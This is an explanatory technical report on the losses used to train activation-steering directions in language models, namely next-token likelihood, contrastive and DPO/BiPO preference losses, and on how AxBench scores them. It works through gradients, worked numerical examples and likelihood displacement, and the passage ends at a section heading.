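# Training objectives for steering directions in language models: next-token likelihood and preference losses

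## Steering directions and how their effects are scored

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes while producing each word, without changing its weights. A common example is a model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers, whatever the user asks. Fine-tuning, which does change the weights, can produce much the same behaviour, and so can a system prompt. Steering appeals to researchers because the edit is small enough to inspect and an operator can turn it up, down or off while the model runs.

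A steering direction is a vector, or a slightly larger matrix edit, and each concept has its own. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, credit a 2022 paper by Nishant Subramani and colleagues with showing that one fixed vector can control a model. Finding a good vector is harder. Training with a likelihood loss raises the probability of texts that contain the concept, while training with a preference loss makes the model rate such a text above a neutral answer to the same instruction. Which loss gives the better direction depends a good deal on how the directions are scored, so this report explains the scoring before the losses.

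### What a steering direction edits

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Each layer computes a new list of vectors from the previous layer's list, as *ReFT* (2024) describes, and the model makes its predictions from the last list. Within a layer, the attention and feed-forward parts add their results to each token's incoming vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. It contains about 2,000 numbers per token in a model with two billion parameters, and Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025) gives 4,096 as typical for seven billion. Each layer takes this sum as input, so anything an experimenter adds to it at a middle layer affects the computation in all later layers.

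The simplest edit adds the same vector every time:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the residual stream of one token at one chosen layer, *v* is the steering direction and α is the steering factor. Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, a larger positive α steers it more strongly toward the concept, and a negative α steers it away. α and *v* affect the model only through their product, so doubling α has the same effect as doubling *v*. Some training methods fix α at 1, while others draw it at random at every step. The vector α*v* does not depend on *h*, so for a given α, a question about cooking and a question about tax get the same one. It always lies along a single line, which is why the literature calls this a rank-one edit.

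Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, compare such vectors with two richer edits, both of rank 4. The first is LoReFT, short for low-rank linear subspace representation fine-tuning, from the *ReFT* paper:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(hW_1 + b - hW_2)\,W_2^{\top}$$

In this formula, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are matrices with one row for each number in *h* and four columns, and *b* is four numbers. The columns of *W*₂ are four perpendicular directions of unit length. The product *hW*₂ gives the current coordinates of *h* along those directions, and *hW*₁ + *b* gives their target values. Multiplying the difference by *W*₂ᵀ converts it into a change to the stream. At α = 1 the four coordinates reach their targets, at α = 0.5 they move half way, and at α = 2 they move twice as far as the targets. The part of *h* perpendicular to the four directions does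 not change. Unlike a steering vector, LoReFT makes a change that depends on *h*. It also acts only on prompt tokens, whereas the steering vectors in these experiments act on the prompt and on every generated token.

The other edit goes in through the weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a cheap substitute for retraining a whole model:

$$xW_M \;\rightarrow\; xW_M + \alpha\,xW_1W_2^{\top}$$

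In this formula *x* is the input to one linear component of the model, *W*_M is that component's frozen weight matrix, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are again thin matrices with four columns. Strictly speaking, LoRA edits the weights, since an engineer can permanently merge the product of *W*₁ and *W*₂ into *W*_M. It still belongs in the comparison because its effect on the activations is to add a vector confined to four dimensions.

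The three edits differ in size. At a width of 4,096, a steering vector has 4,096 numbers, while a rank-4 LoRA edit to a square weight matrix has 32,768. Wu, Yu and colleagues also apply the rank-4 edits at four layers and the vector at one. Either kind of loss can train any of the three edits, so a comparison of losses is informative only when both losses train the same kind of edit.

### A baseline without training

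There is also a way to get a steering vector with no loss whatever. Run the model on texts that contain the concept and on texts that do not, collect the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

*H*⁺ holds the activations from texts with the concept and *H*⁻ those from texts without it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, include this difference of means among their baselines under the name DiffMean. (Zhengxuan Wu is first author of both 2025 papers, hence the second surname.)

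The method is quick, but it includes no check that adding *v* back into the model changes the output as intended. The subtraction also keeps every average difference between the two sets of texts, including unwanted ones. If the gambling texts are chattier than the others, some chattiness goes into the vector. Bao and colleagues note that vectors made this way often steer less effectively than optimized vectors, which is the reason for using a loss.

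### The AxBench task

Most of the evidence on the two kinds of loss comes from AxBench, a benchmark for steering a model towards hundreds of different concepts. Its concepts are short labels for the features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without supervision to break a model's activations down into tens of thousands of separate features. A language model writes each label from the texts that activate the feature, and the website Neuronpedia publishes the labels. AxBench uses four sets of 500 labels, one from each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google. A typical label is "terms related to online gambling and casinos". Others are clumsier and would be hard even for a human to write about, such as "specific names and geographical locations, particularly related to legal cases or contexts".

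The labels do not always describe the features well. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label sparse-autoencoder features, which then performed almost as well as LoRA on AxBench. This suggests that the original results underestimated the features. Inaccurate labels matter less for a comparison of losses, because both kinds of loss use training texts that illustrate the label, so an inaccurate label gives neither an obvious advantage.

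The texts come from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. AxBench has 144 examples for each concept. Half are steered responses, which contain the concept, and half are neutral responses to different instructions. These examples suit a likelihood loss, which needs only an instruction and a steered response. A preference loss also needs a neutral response to the same instruction, which the original data lacked. Wu, Yu and colleagues therefore generated neutral responses to the 72 instructions that already had steered ones, which gave 72 triples per concept.

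In one of their triples, the request is to list some minor houses in the fantasy series *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the concept is gambling. The steered response is a flowery paragraph that compares House Tarly to a sound strategy at a table game, House Martell to a slot machine paying out, and House Tyrell to chips on a roulette table. The neutral response is a bare list of ten houses. In another triple, the question is what a fixed asset is, the concept is biochemical compounds, and the steered response compares the asset to a protein.

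Besides gambling, the two answers in the gambling pair differ in format and in how many houses they name. One is prose that names four, and the other is a list that names ten. A preference loss rewards the model for telling the answers apart by any of these differences, not only the one the experimenter cares about. Some of the unintended differences should average out over 72 varied instructions, but the habit of answering in extended metaphor may not, since it appears in both published examples.

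For each concept, AxBench tests the steered model on ten instructions not used in training, drawn from AlpacaEval, a public collection of requests for evaluating assistants. The model answers all ten at each of a fixed series of steering factors. The answers to five instructions determine which factor has the best overall score, and the answers to the other five at that factor give the final score. Wu, Yu and colleagues try 14 factors, so a single direction requires 140 answers, of which five count towards its final score. Five answers are very few for any one concept, but averages over 500 concepts rest on 2,500 answers and are much steadier.

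AxBench also has a bias in its training data. It sorts concepts into text, code and mathematics and takes the training instructions for each genre from matching datasets. A steering direction for a mathematical concept is therefore trained on school mathematics problems but tested on general requests. Steering scores differ markedly between the three genres, and Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is the cause. They removed it for their experiments on the larger Gemma-3 models but kept the original data for Gemma-2.

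### The overall score

A language model judges each answer and gives it three scores, each 0, 1 or 2. The concept score measures how well the answer brings in the concept, the instruction score how well it responds to the request, and the fluency score how well it reads. The instruction score is weaker than its name suggests, because under the judge's prompt, which Wu, Arora and colleagues print in full, it depends only on whether the answer relates to the topic of the instruction. The gambling paragraph about Westeros could therefore get full marks for instruction however poor it is as a list, and so could an answer with the facts wrong.

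The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

If an answer scores 1.5 for concept, 1.0 for instruction and 1.2 for fluency, the reciprocals are 0.667, 1 and 0.833, which add up to 2.5, so the harmonic mean is 3 divided by 2.5, or 1.2. The ordinary average is close, at 1.23. The two differ more when one score is low. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 0 has an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of zero, because the harmonic mean approaches zero as any one score does.

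The overall score is zero if either the concept score or the fluency score is zero. This is sensible for steering because it gives no credit to a model that ignores the steering and answers normally, which gets 0 for the concept, or to one that repeats the word "casino" until it reaches the length limit, which gets 0 for fluency.

The judge gives only whole numbers, so a single answer can have just five overall scores: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Fractional scores like those in the worked example come from averaging over many answers. The benchmark combines the three scores for each answer before averaging, and reversing these steps can change the result. Suppose one answer gets 0 for the concept and 2 for the other two scores, and another gets 0 for the instruction and 2 for the other two. The average scores are 1, 1 and 2, with a harmonic mean of 1.2, but the benchmark gives an overall score of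 0 because each answer scores 0. The overall score therefore can't be calculated from the three averages alone.

Wu, Yu and colleagues repeated two of their set-ups three times with different random seeds and found that the best steering scores differed by at most 0.05. They ran everything else once. A gap of 0.02 between two losses on one set of concepts is therefore weak evidence, although the same gap across many sets would be stronger evidence. They also found that directions trained on texts without an end-of-text marker scored higher, and wondered whether the judge gives longer answers higher scores.

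### Two claims about preference losses

The case for preference losses includes two distinct claims. The first is that they induce concepts more strongly, so that the concept appears more often or more fully in the steered answers. The second is that they have fewer side effects, meaning less damage to fluency, attention to the request, and the model's general abilities. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue mainly from the overall score, on which their preference loss generally beats the likelihood loss. A higher overall score could result from stronger concepts, fewer side effects, or both.

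Answers with different faults can have the same overall score. An answer with 2 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 1 for fluency scores 1.2 overall, and so does an answer with 1 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. The first expresses the concept fully but follows the request poorly, and the second does the reverse. If a new loss raises the overall score to 1.5, it may have turned either answer into one with 2, 2 and 1. The improvement would come entirely from fewer side effects in the first case and entirely from stronger induction of the concept in the second.

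Splitting the score into its three parts helps separate stronger concept induction from fewer side effects, but not fully, because each direction is scored at the steering factor that gave it the best overall score. A direction that does little damage can therefore be used at a higher factor, which raises its concept score and makes fewer side effects look like stronger induction. A test of induction strength would compare two directions' concept scores at factors where both do equal damage, and a test of side effects would compare their damage at factors where both express the concept equally well.

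AxBench does not measure some of the damage that steering can do. Bao and colleagues treat the loss of general ability separately from steering scores, and warn that steering at every token can badly degrade a model even when the steering factor is carefully chosen. A direction could score 1.5 on AxBench and still make the model worse at arithmetic.

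## Training on concept examples by next-token likelihood

The likelihood loss trains a steering direction by next-token prediction, the same objective used to pretrain language models. Bao and colleagues describe it as a common way to train steering vectors. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) train some vectors with this loss and others with a preference loss to study how steering makes a model refuse or comply with requests.

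### The loss and its gradient

A training step starts from an instruction and its steered response, joined into one text. The frozen model reads the whole text, and at the chosen layer the training program adds α*v* to the residual stream of every token. The later layers compute from the altered stream. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss uses only the probability of the token that does come next in the steered response. The model always sees the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written others itself. The loss is

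$$L(v) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\,(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t};\; h \leftarrow h + \alpha v)$$

Here *x* is the instruction, *y*ₜ is the *t*-th response token, and *T* is the number of response tokens. Instruction tokens receive the vector but add nothing to the loss. With natural logarithms, a response token with probability 0.6 adds 0.51, one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, and one with probability 1 adds nothing.

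Backpropagation then computes how the loss would change if the stream changed slightly at each token. Write *g*ᵢ for this gradient at token *i*. It is a vector as wide as the stream, and it points in the direction that would raise the loss fastest. Every token receives the same α*v*, so a small change in *v* shifts every token's stream by α times that change, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_v L = \alpha \sum_i g_i$$

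The sum covers the instruction and the response. Wu, Yu and colleagues state the same result as a lemma, with one symbol for the whole gradient that reaches the layer. The model's weights stay frozen, so the optimizer changes only *v*, moving it against this gradient. (When the same loss trains a LoRA or LoReFT edit, the gradient goes to the edit's small matrices instead.)

The gradient for *v* is summed over tokens, so *v* can't be adjusted separately for each one, and contributions in opposite directions cancel. If training draws the factor α at random, steps with large factors have more influence on *v*.

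The gradients begin at the model's output, where each possible next token has a raw score, or logit, which the model converts into a probability. For a correct token *y* with logit *z* and probability *p*, and any other token *j*,

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_j} = p_j$$

The quantity 1 − *p* measures the error at each position. It is close to 0 when the model assigns the token a high probability and close to 1 when it assigns the token a very low one. Backpropagation carries these errors back through the later layers to the point where the vector is applied.

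Wu, Yu and colleagues train a steering vector in Gemma-2-2B with only 36 updates of *v*, going through the 72 steered responses six times in batches of 12.

### From single sentences to concepts

The method began with a narrower goal, which was to make GPT-2 write a given sentence word for word. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) trained a separate vector for each sentence, using the smallest version of the model (117 million parameters). They started from a random vector, ran the frozen model on the sentence without any instruction, and adjusted the vector to maximise the sentence's log-probability. To test a vector, they gave the model only the vector and a start token, and let it write the most probable token at each step.

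Adding the vector at every token in layer 6 of 12 reproduced the target sentences with a BLEU score of 100 out of 100, where BLEU measures overlapping word sequences. Adding it only at the first token still gave 99.8. The score fell to 34 at the input embeddings and to 7 just before the output. The vectors recovered real sentences better than shuffled ones, and shuffled ones better than random tokens, so they depended on what GPT-2 had learned about English.

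Subramani and colleagues also computed a sentiment direction, rather than training it directly, by subtracting the mean of the trained vectors for 100 negative review sentences from the mean for 100 positive ones. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" made GPT-2 write that they were very tasty. Subtracting the same amount from the vector for a sentence praising the taste of something made GPT-2 repeat the word "bitter" over and over.

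AxBench's supervised steering vector drops the subtraction. Wu, Arora and colleagues train one vector on all the steered responses for a concept, each to a different instruction. Although a single vector can reproduce one sentence, 72 responses of about 100 tokens contain some 7,000 tokens, far too many for one vector to reproduce. It can lower the loss on all of them mainly through what they have in common, which ought to be the concept. The formula is the one above with α fixed at 1. (Their printed version lacks the minus sign, but the text says that the method maximises the probability.)

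This vector scored worst of all the steering methods in AxBench, and the published sample of its output is gibberish. The loss was probably not the main cause, because Wu, Yu and colleagues kept the same loss but used random steering factors during training, and raised the score on one set of concepts from 0.07 to 0.66. Two of AxBench's choices may also have hurt the vector. Wu, Arora and colleagues selected its training settings by how well it detected concepts, not by how well it steered. In their tests, they also multiplied each vector by both the steering factor and the largest activation of the concept, which suits vectors of length 1. The supervised vector was their only trained vector not constrained to that length, so the extra multiplication could easily have made it too strong.

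### ReFT-r1 and concept detection

Wu, Arora and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning), keeps the likelihood loss but also trains the vector to detect the concept in a text. The vector *w* has length 1. For each token the method computes an activation, which is large when the token's stream already points along *w*:

$$a_i = \max(0,\; h_i \cdot w)$$

It then averages the *k* largest activations in the text and adds *w* to every token with that average as its strength:

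$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + s\,w, \qquad s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j$$

If *k* is 2 and the activations are 30, 20, 4 and 0, every token receives 25*w*. The full loss is

$$L(w) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\,(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t};\; h \leftarrow h + s w) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} a_i$$

The second term penalises activations outside the top *k*, with weight λ. In the example, it adds 4λ. It is meant to make *w* respond to only a few tokens, so that a gambling vector responds to "roulette" but not to "house" or "the".

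Making the strength depend on *w* also changes the gradient of the likelihood term. Write *G* for the sum of the *g*ᵢ and *h̄* for the average stream of the top *k* tokens. The chain rule now gives

$$sG + (G \cdot w)\,\bar{h}$$

The first part is the earlier result with *s* in place of α, and the second is new. When a stronger *w* would lower the loss, *G*·*w* is negative, and the update moves *w* towards *h̄*, a direction already present when the model reads about the concept. A plain steering vector is trained only to produce the right output, so its update has no such second part.

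During training, ReFT-r1 computes the strength *s* partly from the steered response. After training, the model has to generate that response itself, so ReFT-r1 uses a chosen steering factor instead.

ReFT-r1 steered far better than the supervised vector. Later results suggest that it gained more from a sensible strength during training than from learning detection and steering together, which Wu, Arora and colleagues had suggested might be the key to progress. Plain vectors that Wu, Yu and colleagues trained with the likelihood loss and random factors outscored the published ReFT-r1 results on all four Gemma-2 concept sets, though the comparison isn't controlled because the two papers tuned their methods differently.

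### What the loss rewards besides the concept

The likelihood loss rewards any change that makes the steered responses more probable, and those responses share features besides the concept. AxBench prompts gpt-4o-mini to work the concept into its answer without copying the words of the label, "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", and to write plain text without formatting. Gemma often uses headings and bold lists, which appear in several of AxBench's published samples even under steering. A vector makes all 72 responses more probable, whatever the concept, if it stops Gemma from writing lists or favours gpt-4o-mini's usual phrases or single long paragraphs. If the training texts include an end-of-text marker, the vector can also learn to end responses after about 100 tokens.

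The style of the training examples affects the vector only where it differs from what the frozen model would have written, because tokens the model already expects produce little error. Training on Gemma's own responses would probably add less foreign style to the vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues mention that they have not yet tried such examples.

In one AxBench sample, Wu, Arora and colleagues weakly steered Gemma-2-9B with a ReFT-r1 vector for positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences, and asked it to explain natural selection. The answer compared natural selection to children competing in a playground, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. Extended metaphor is common in the training responses, so weak steering may have brought out that style before the concept. But this is only one answer, and Gemma may well explain natural selection like this without steering.

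### How the error signal divides among tokens

An invented example shows how much of the training signal can come from tokens that have little to do with the concept. Suppose a steered response has 60 tokens. Ten express the concept, and the frozen model gives each a probability of 0.01. The other 50 are ordinary words, each with a probability of 0.6.

| Tokens | Number | Probability | Error per token | Total error | Total loss |
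|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 46.1 |
| Other | 50 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 20.0 | 25.5 |

The concept tokens make up 64% of the loss but only a third of the error signal, because a token's loss grows without limit as its probability falls, while its error can't exceed 1. Fifty mildly surprising words can therefore contribute more to the error signal than ten very surprising ones.

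The effect on the vector depends on whether the errors point in the same direction from one response to the next. Suppose the concept errors always do. Over 72 responses they add up to 72 × 9.9, or 713. If the other errors point in an unrelated direction for each response, because one text is about Westeros and another about accounting, they largely cancel, and their sum has a typical size of 20 × √72, or 170. The concept errors then have a total about four times as large, even though they made up the smaller share of the error in every response.

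Shared style does not cancel. If 5 of the 20 units come from gpt-4o-mini's habits and point the same way every time, they add up to 360, half as much as the concept. More training responses from the same writer would not help, because the style would grow in step with the concept. (The calculation is idealised. It treats the errors within each group as if they all pointed one way, and it ignores the later layers, which may amplify some errors and shrink others on the way back.)

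The division among tokens matters most when there are few examples to average over. With a single sentence, nothing cancels between examples, which suited Subramani and colleagues because they wanted to recover the whole sentence. In a batch of 12, the concept total is 119 and the total for the rest is about 69, so each update is fairly noisy, though the noise shrinks over the whole run.

The large share of ordinary tokens in the examples should do much less harm when the concept is distinctive and the instructions are varied than when the concept is faint. Adding gambling to an answer about accounting requires many unexpected words. Another AxBench concept, "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", describes much of ordinary prose, so its tokens would already be fairly probable and would add little to the loss. A vector for that concept could consist largely of the writer's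 style. A neutral response to the same instruction could cancel some of the remaining style if it is written in that style too.

### Strengths, and what is missing

The likelihood loss needs no paired data, and Wu, Arora and colleagues estimate that the 144 training examples for each concept in the original AxBench data cost about 0.8 cents. When they trained ReFT-r1 on 6 to 144 examples, performance levelled off as the number grew, so fewer than 144 may be enough.

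The responses stay the same throughout training, and the loss can't fall below zero. The objective doesn't involve comparing the model with a second one or explicitly lowering the probability of another response.

The loss also directly penalises a vector that makes the steered text improbable. If the vector in the example above became strong enough to damage Gemma's grammar, the probability of each of the 50 ordinary tokens might fall from 0.6 to 0.1. Their contribution to the loss would then rise from 25.5 to 115. Even if the vector made all ten concept tokens certain, that would reduce the loss by only 46. The ordinary tokens therefore protect fluency, even though they dilute the concept signal. A loss that depends only on the gap between two responses lacks this protection, because the gap can widen while both responses become less probable.

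The protection applies only to the steering factors used in training, and only when the preceding words are correct. When a steered model generates its own text, it has to continue from any mistakes it makes.

The loss has no term for what the direction should leave unchanged. It partly rewards answering the instruction, because the steered responses do so, if imperfectly. For example, the one that compares a fixed asset to a protein still explains that fixed assets support a business over long periods. But Bao and colleagues point out that AxBench's training data represent only the concept, not the trade-off between including it and fulfilling the instruction. Abilities that the 72 responses don't require have no effect on the loss, so two vectors that make those responses equally probable have the same loss, even if one of them makes the model much worse at arithmetic.

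ReFT-r1's extra penalty does not change this. It limits which tokens activate *w*, but the method still adds *w* to every token. AxBench's neutral responses show how the model normally behaves, but Wu, Arora and colleagues discard them when they train their fine-tuning baselines with this loss. Adding them as targets would not solve the problem, because the loss would then train the same vector to make answers both with and without the concept more probable. A loss has to treat the two kinds of response differently to use the neutral ones.

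## Contrastive losses and preference losses tied to the unsteered model

The simplest way to treat the two kinds of response differently is to raise the log-probability of one and lower that of the other. Write *y*⁺ for the steered response to an instruction, *y*⁻ for the neutral response to the same instruction, and *p*ᵥ for the model's probabilities while the vector *v* is switched on. The contrastive loss is

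$$L(v) = -\big[\log p_v(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_v(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the likelihood loss on the steered response. The second is the same loss on the neutral response with its sign reversed, which pushes *v* toward making the neutral response less probable.

### What the subtraction cancels

The gradient for *v* is now the gradient from the steered response minus the gradient from the neutral one. If both responses begin with the same words, the model does the same computation for those words, so their contributions cancel exactly. After the first difference, the contexts differ and the gradients cancel only approximately, but the effect of a feature that changes *v* in the same way in both responses still mostly cancels.

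In the invented example from the last section, the concept contributed 713 units of error signal over 72 steered responses, and gpt-4o-mini's habits contributed 360. If gpt-4o-mini also writes the neutral responses and its habits are just as strong there, the subtraction removes all 360 units and leaves the concept's 713. If the habits are weaker in the neutral responses, at 2 units each instead of 5, then 3 units from the habits remain per pair, or 216 in all.

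Subtracting the neutral response's term removes the writer's style from the loss, but it also removes the protection for fluency. The likelihood loss penalises a vector that damages the model's grammar, because ordinary words become less probable. If the neutral response has as many ordinary words and they suffer the same damage, the changes in the two terms cancel and the contrastive loss stays the same.

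### Widening the gap by lowering both probabilities

The contrastive loss also has no lower bound. The log-probability of the steered response can't rise above zero, but that of the neutral response can keep falling. For example, if a vector lowers the steered response's log-probability from −150 to −170 and the neutral response's from −40 to −100, the loss falls by 40 even though the steered response has become less probable.

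Nor does the pressure on the neutral response ease as training succeeds. Pushing a neutral token's probability down from 0.6 to 0.1 raises its error from 0.4 to 0.9, so the next push is harder. (A real transformer rescales its stream before the output, which does set a limit on how improbable a token can get, but the model writes gibberish long before it reaches that limit.)

A preference loss can fall while the preferred responses lose probability, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They tested three open models that had to say in one token whether they agreed with a statement. Each model first had a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer, then trained on a single prompt with DPO, the preference loss on which BiPO is based. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99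 to 0.03 at its lowest point, on average over ten runs. This was harmless because "yes" and other spellings gained probability instead. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes", the opposite answer, was among the tokens that gained most.

The geometry of the output layer explains how this can happen. A token's logit is the inner product of the model's final vector with a fixed vector for that token. Suppose these fixed vectors have only two numbers: (2, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". The fastest way to raise the logit of "No" relative to "Never" is to move the final vector along their difference, (−1, 2). One step changes the logit of "No" by 0, that of "Never" by −5 and that of "Yes" by +4. If "No" started with a probability of 0.85, "Never" with 0.10 and "Yes" with 0.05, then "Yes" becomes the most likely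 token at about 0.76, while "No" falls to about 0.24 and "Never" to about 0.0002.

Displacement comes from similarity between the preferred and rejected responses. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so the difference between their vectors contains little of it. To measure similarity between longer responses, Razin and colleagues sum the model's final vectors over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. In the datasets they examined, the pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement.

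This creates a trade-off for steering. A steered and a neutral response that differ only in the concept would isolate it best, because everything else cancels, but such a pair is also the most prone to displacement. The gambling pair, a flowery paragraph against a bare list, is probably less prone to displacement but isolates the concept less cleanly. It is unclear how much displacement affects steering directions, since Razin and colleagues trained models rather than vectors, and one vector added at a middle layer has far fewer degrees of freedom.

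The damage can be serious with full-length answers. In one of their experiments, preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses were most similar prevented this, and worked better than adding a likelihood loss on the preferred response.

### From DPO to BiPO

Preference losses keep the subtraction but pass the result through a function that flattens out as the gap grows. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023 as a shortcut for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The longer procedure first fits a reward *r*(*x*, *y*) to people's choices between pairs of responses. It then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from its starting point, the reference model. Formally, it maximises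 the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two models' probabilities differ. The best possible model under this objective has a known form:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

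In the usual model of human choice, due to Bradley and Terry, a person prefers *y*⁺ to *y*⁻ with probability σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Both responses answer the same instruction, so *Z*(*x*) cancels in the difference. The difference then depends only on the two language models, and DPO can train the language model directly to make the observed choices probable, without fitting a separate reward.

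Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, replaced the trainable weights with a steering vector. The reference model is then simply the same model with the vector switched off, so one copy of the model is enough. Their margin is

$$\Delta(v) = \log \frac{p_v(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_v(y^- \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}$$

It measures how much more the vector has helped the steered response than the neutral one. (In their own data, *y*⁻ is a response showing the opposite behaviour, such as turning down power, rather than a neutral one.) The loss in bi-directional preference optimization, or BiPO, is

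$$L(v, d) = -\log \sigma\big(d\,\beta\,\Delta(dv)\big)$$

For each batch, the program draws *d* as +1 or −1 with equal probability. When *d* is +1, it adds the vector and the loss favors *y*⁺ over *y*⁻. When *d* is −1, it subtracts the vector and the loss favors *y*⁻ instead. Cao and colleagues set β to 0.1 and start from a vector of zeros.

The random sign has less effect than the name of the method suggests. While *v* is small, subtracting it has nearly the opposite effect of adding it, so Δ(−*v*) is close to −Δ(*v*). The two minus signs cancel, and both values of *d* give nearly the same gradient. The gradients start to differ only when the vector is strong enough for *v* and −*v* to share an effect, such as damaging the text. Suppose that a large vector of either sign lowers the log-probability of *y*⁻ by 30 and that of *y*⁺ by 10. Δ then rises by 20 for either sign, which lowers the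 loss when *d* is +1 and raises it when *d* is −1. Over many batches these changes roughly offset each other, so the random sign should remove one easy way of widening the gap, but it can't prevent displacement that reverses along with the vector.

### Where the training signal fades

The gradient of the BiPO loss is

$$\nabla_v L = -\,d\,\beta\;\sigma\big(-d\beta\Delta\big)\;\nabla_v\big[\log p_{dv}(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_{dv}(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

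The expression in square brackets is the plain contrast. The unsteered probabilities don't depend on *v*, so they drop out of it and appear only in the weight σ(−*d*βΔ). For a single pair, the reference model therefore affects the gradient's size, including when it shrinks toward zero, but not its direction. In a batch, it also affects which pairs count most, because those with the smallest margins so far get the largest weights.

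In the earlier pair, with *d* = +1, successful training might raise the steered response from −150 to −120 and lower the neutral one from −40 to −60. The steered response gains 30 and the neutral one loses 20, so Δ is 50 and βΔ is 5.

| Stage | Steered response | Neutral response | Δ | Gradient weight | Weight without the reference terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −150 | −40 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.99998 |
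| Later | −120 | −60 | 50 | 0.007 | 0.998 |

The weight has fallen by a factor of 75, but the neutral response's log-probability is still 60 higher than the steered response's, so the neutral response is about 10²⁶ times as probable. Without the reference terms, the weight would have hardly changed, because the logistic function would depend on the remaining gap instead of how much the gap has narrowed.

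The fading weight limits the runaway behaviour of the plain contrast but doesn't prevent displacement. If the same pair had gone to −170 and −100, Δ would be 40 and the loss would have fallen from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the steered response would be less probable than at the start. Razin and colleagues' analysis covers losses with a reference model because the reference terms only change the shape of the function applied to the gap.

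The arithmetic is relevant to a dispute about BiPO's steering vectors, which score only about 0.2 out of 2 on AxBench. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that the reference model is responsible because it encourages the winning response to stay near its original probability. This would hurt most when the unsteered model would hardly ever mention the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

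No term in the loss pulls the steered response back towards its old probability, and more progress always lowers the loss, so this explanation isn't literally correct. But a weaker version fits the numbers well. BiPO measures progress from each pair's starting point, so the signal fades after a margin of about 50, however far apart the two responses were. For example, a pair about attitudes to power might start at −60 for the target response and −50 for its opposite. A margin of 50 could bring them to −40 and −80, putting the target 40 ahead, but the same margin leaves the gambling response 60 behind.

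The fading signal can't be the whole explanation, however. AxBench tries each direction at 14 steering factors, so a higher factor should make up for a vector that points the right way but is too short. A low score at the best factor suggests that the direction is poor, or that its effect doesn't grow smoothly with its length. AdamW, the optimizer that Cao and colleagues used, divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, which partly offsets an overall shrinking of the gradient. And a steered model can express a concept without reproducing the training response. If that response has 100 tokens, raising its log-probability from −150 to −120 raises the typical probability per token from 0.22 to 0.30, which may or may not be enough to bring gambling into a new answer.

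Lowering β would test this directly. At β = 0.01, a margin of 50 would leave the weight at 0.38 instead of 0.007, and training would continue much further. Wu, Yu and colleagues kept β at 0.1 and tuned other settings, such as the layer and the learning rate.

Their version of the loss may also differ from the original. They describe drawing the coefficient from the whole range between −1 and +1, while Cao and colleagues draw only −1 or +1. This may just be loose notation, but if they did sample it that way, the coefficient multiplies both the vector and the margin, so the early gradient scales with the coefficient's square and is on average a third of the original. They also used fewer pairs, with 72 per concept on AxBench compared with 307 to 700 for the personas and hallucination in the original experiments.

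### BiPO's original experiments

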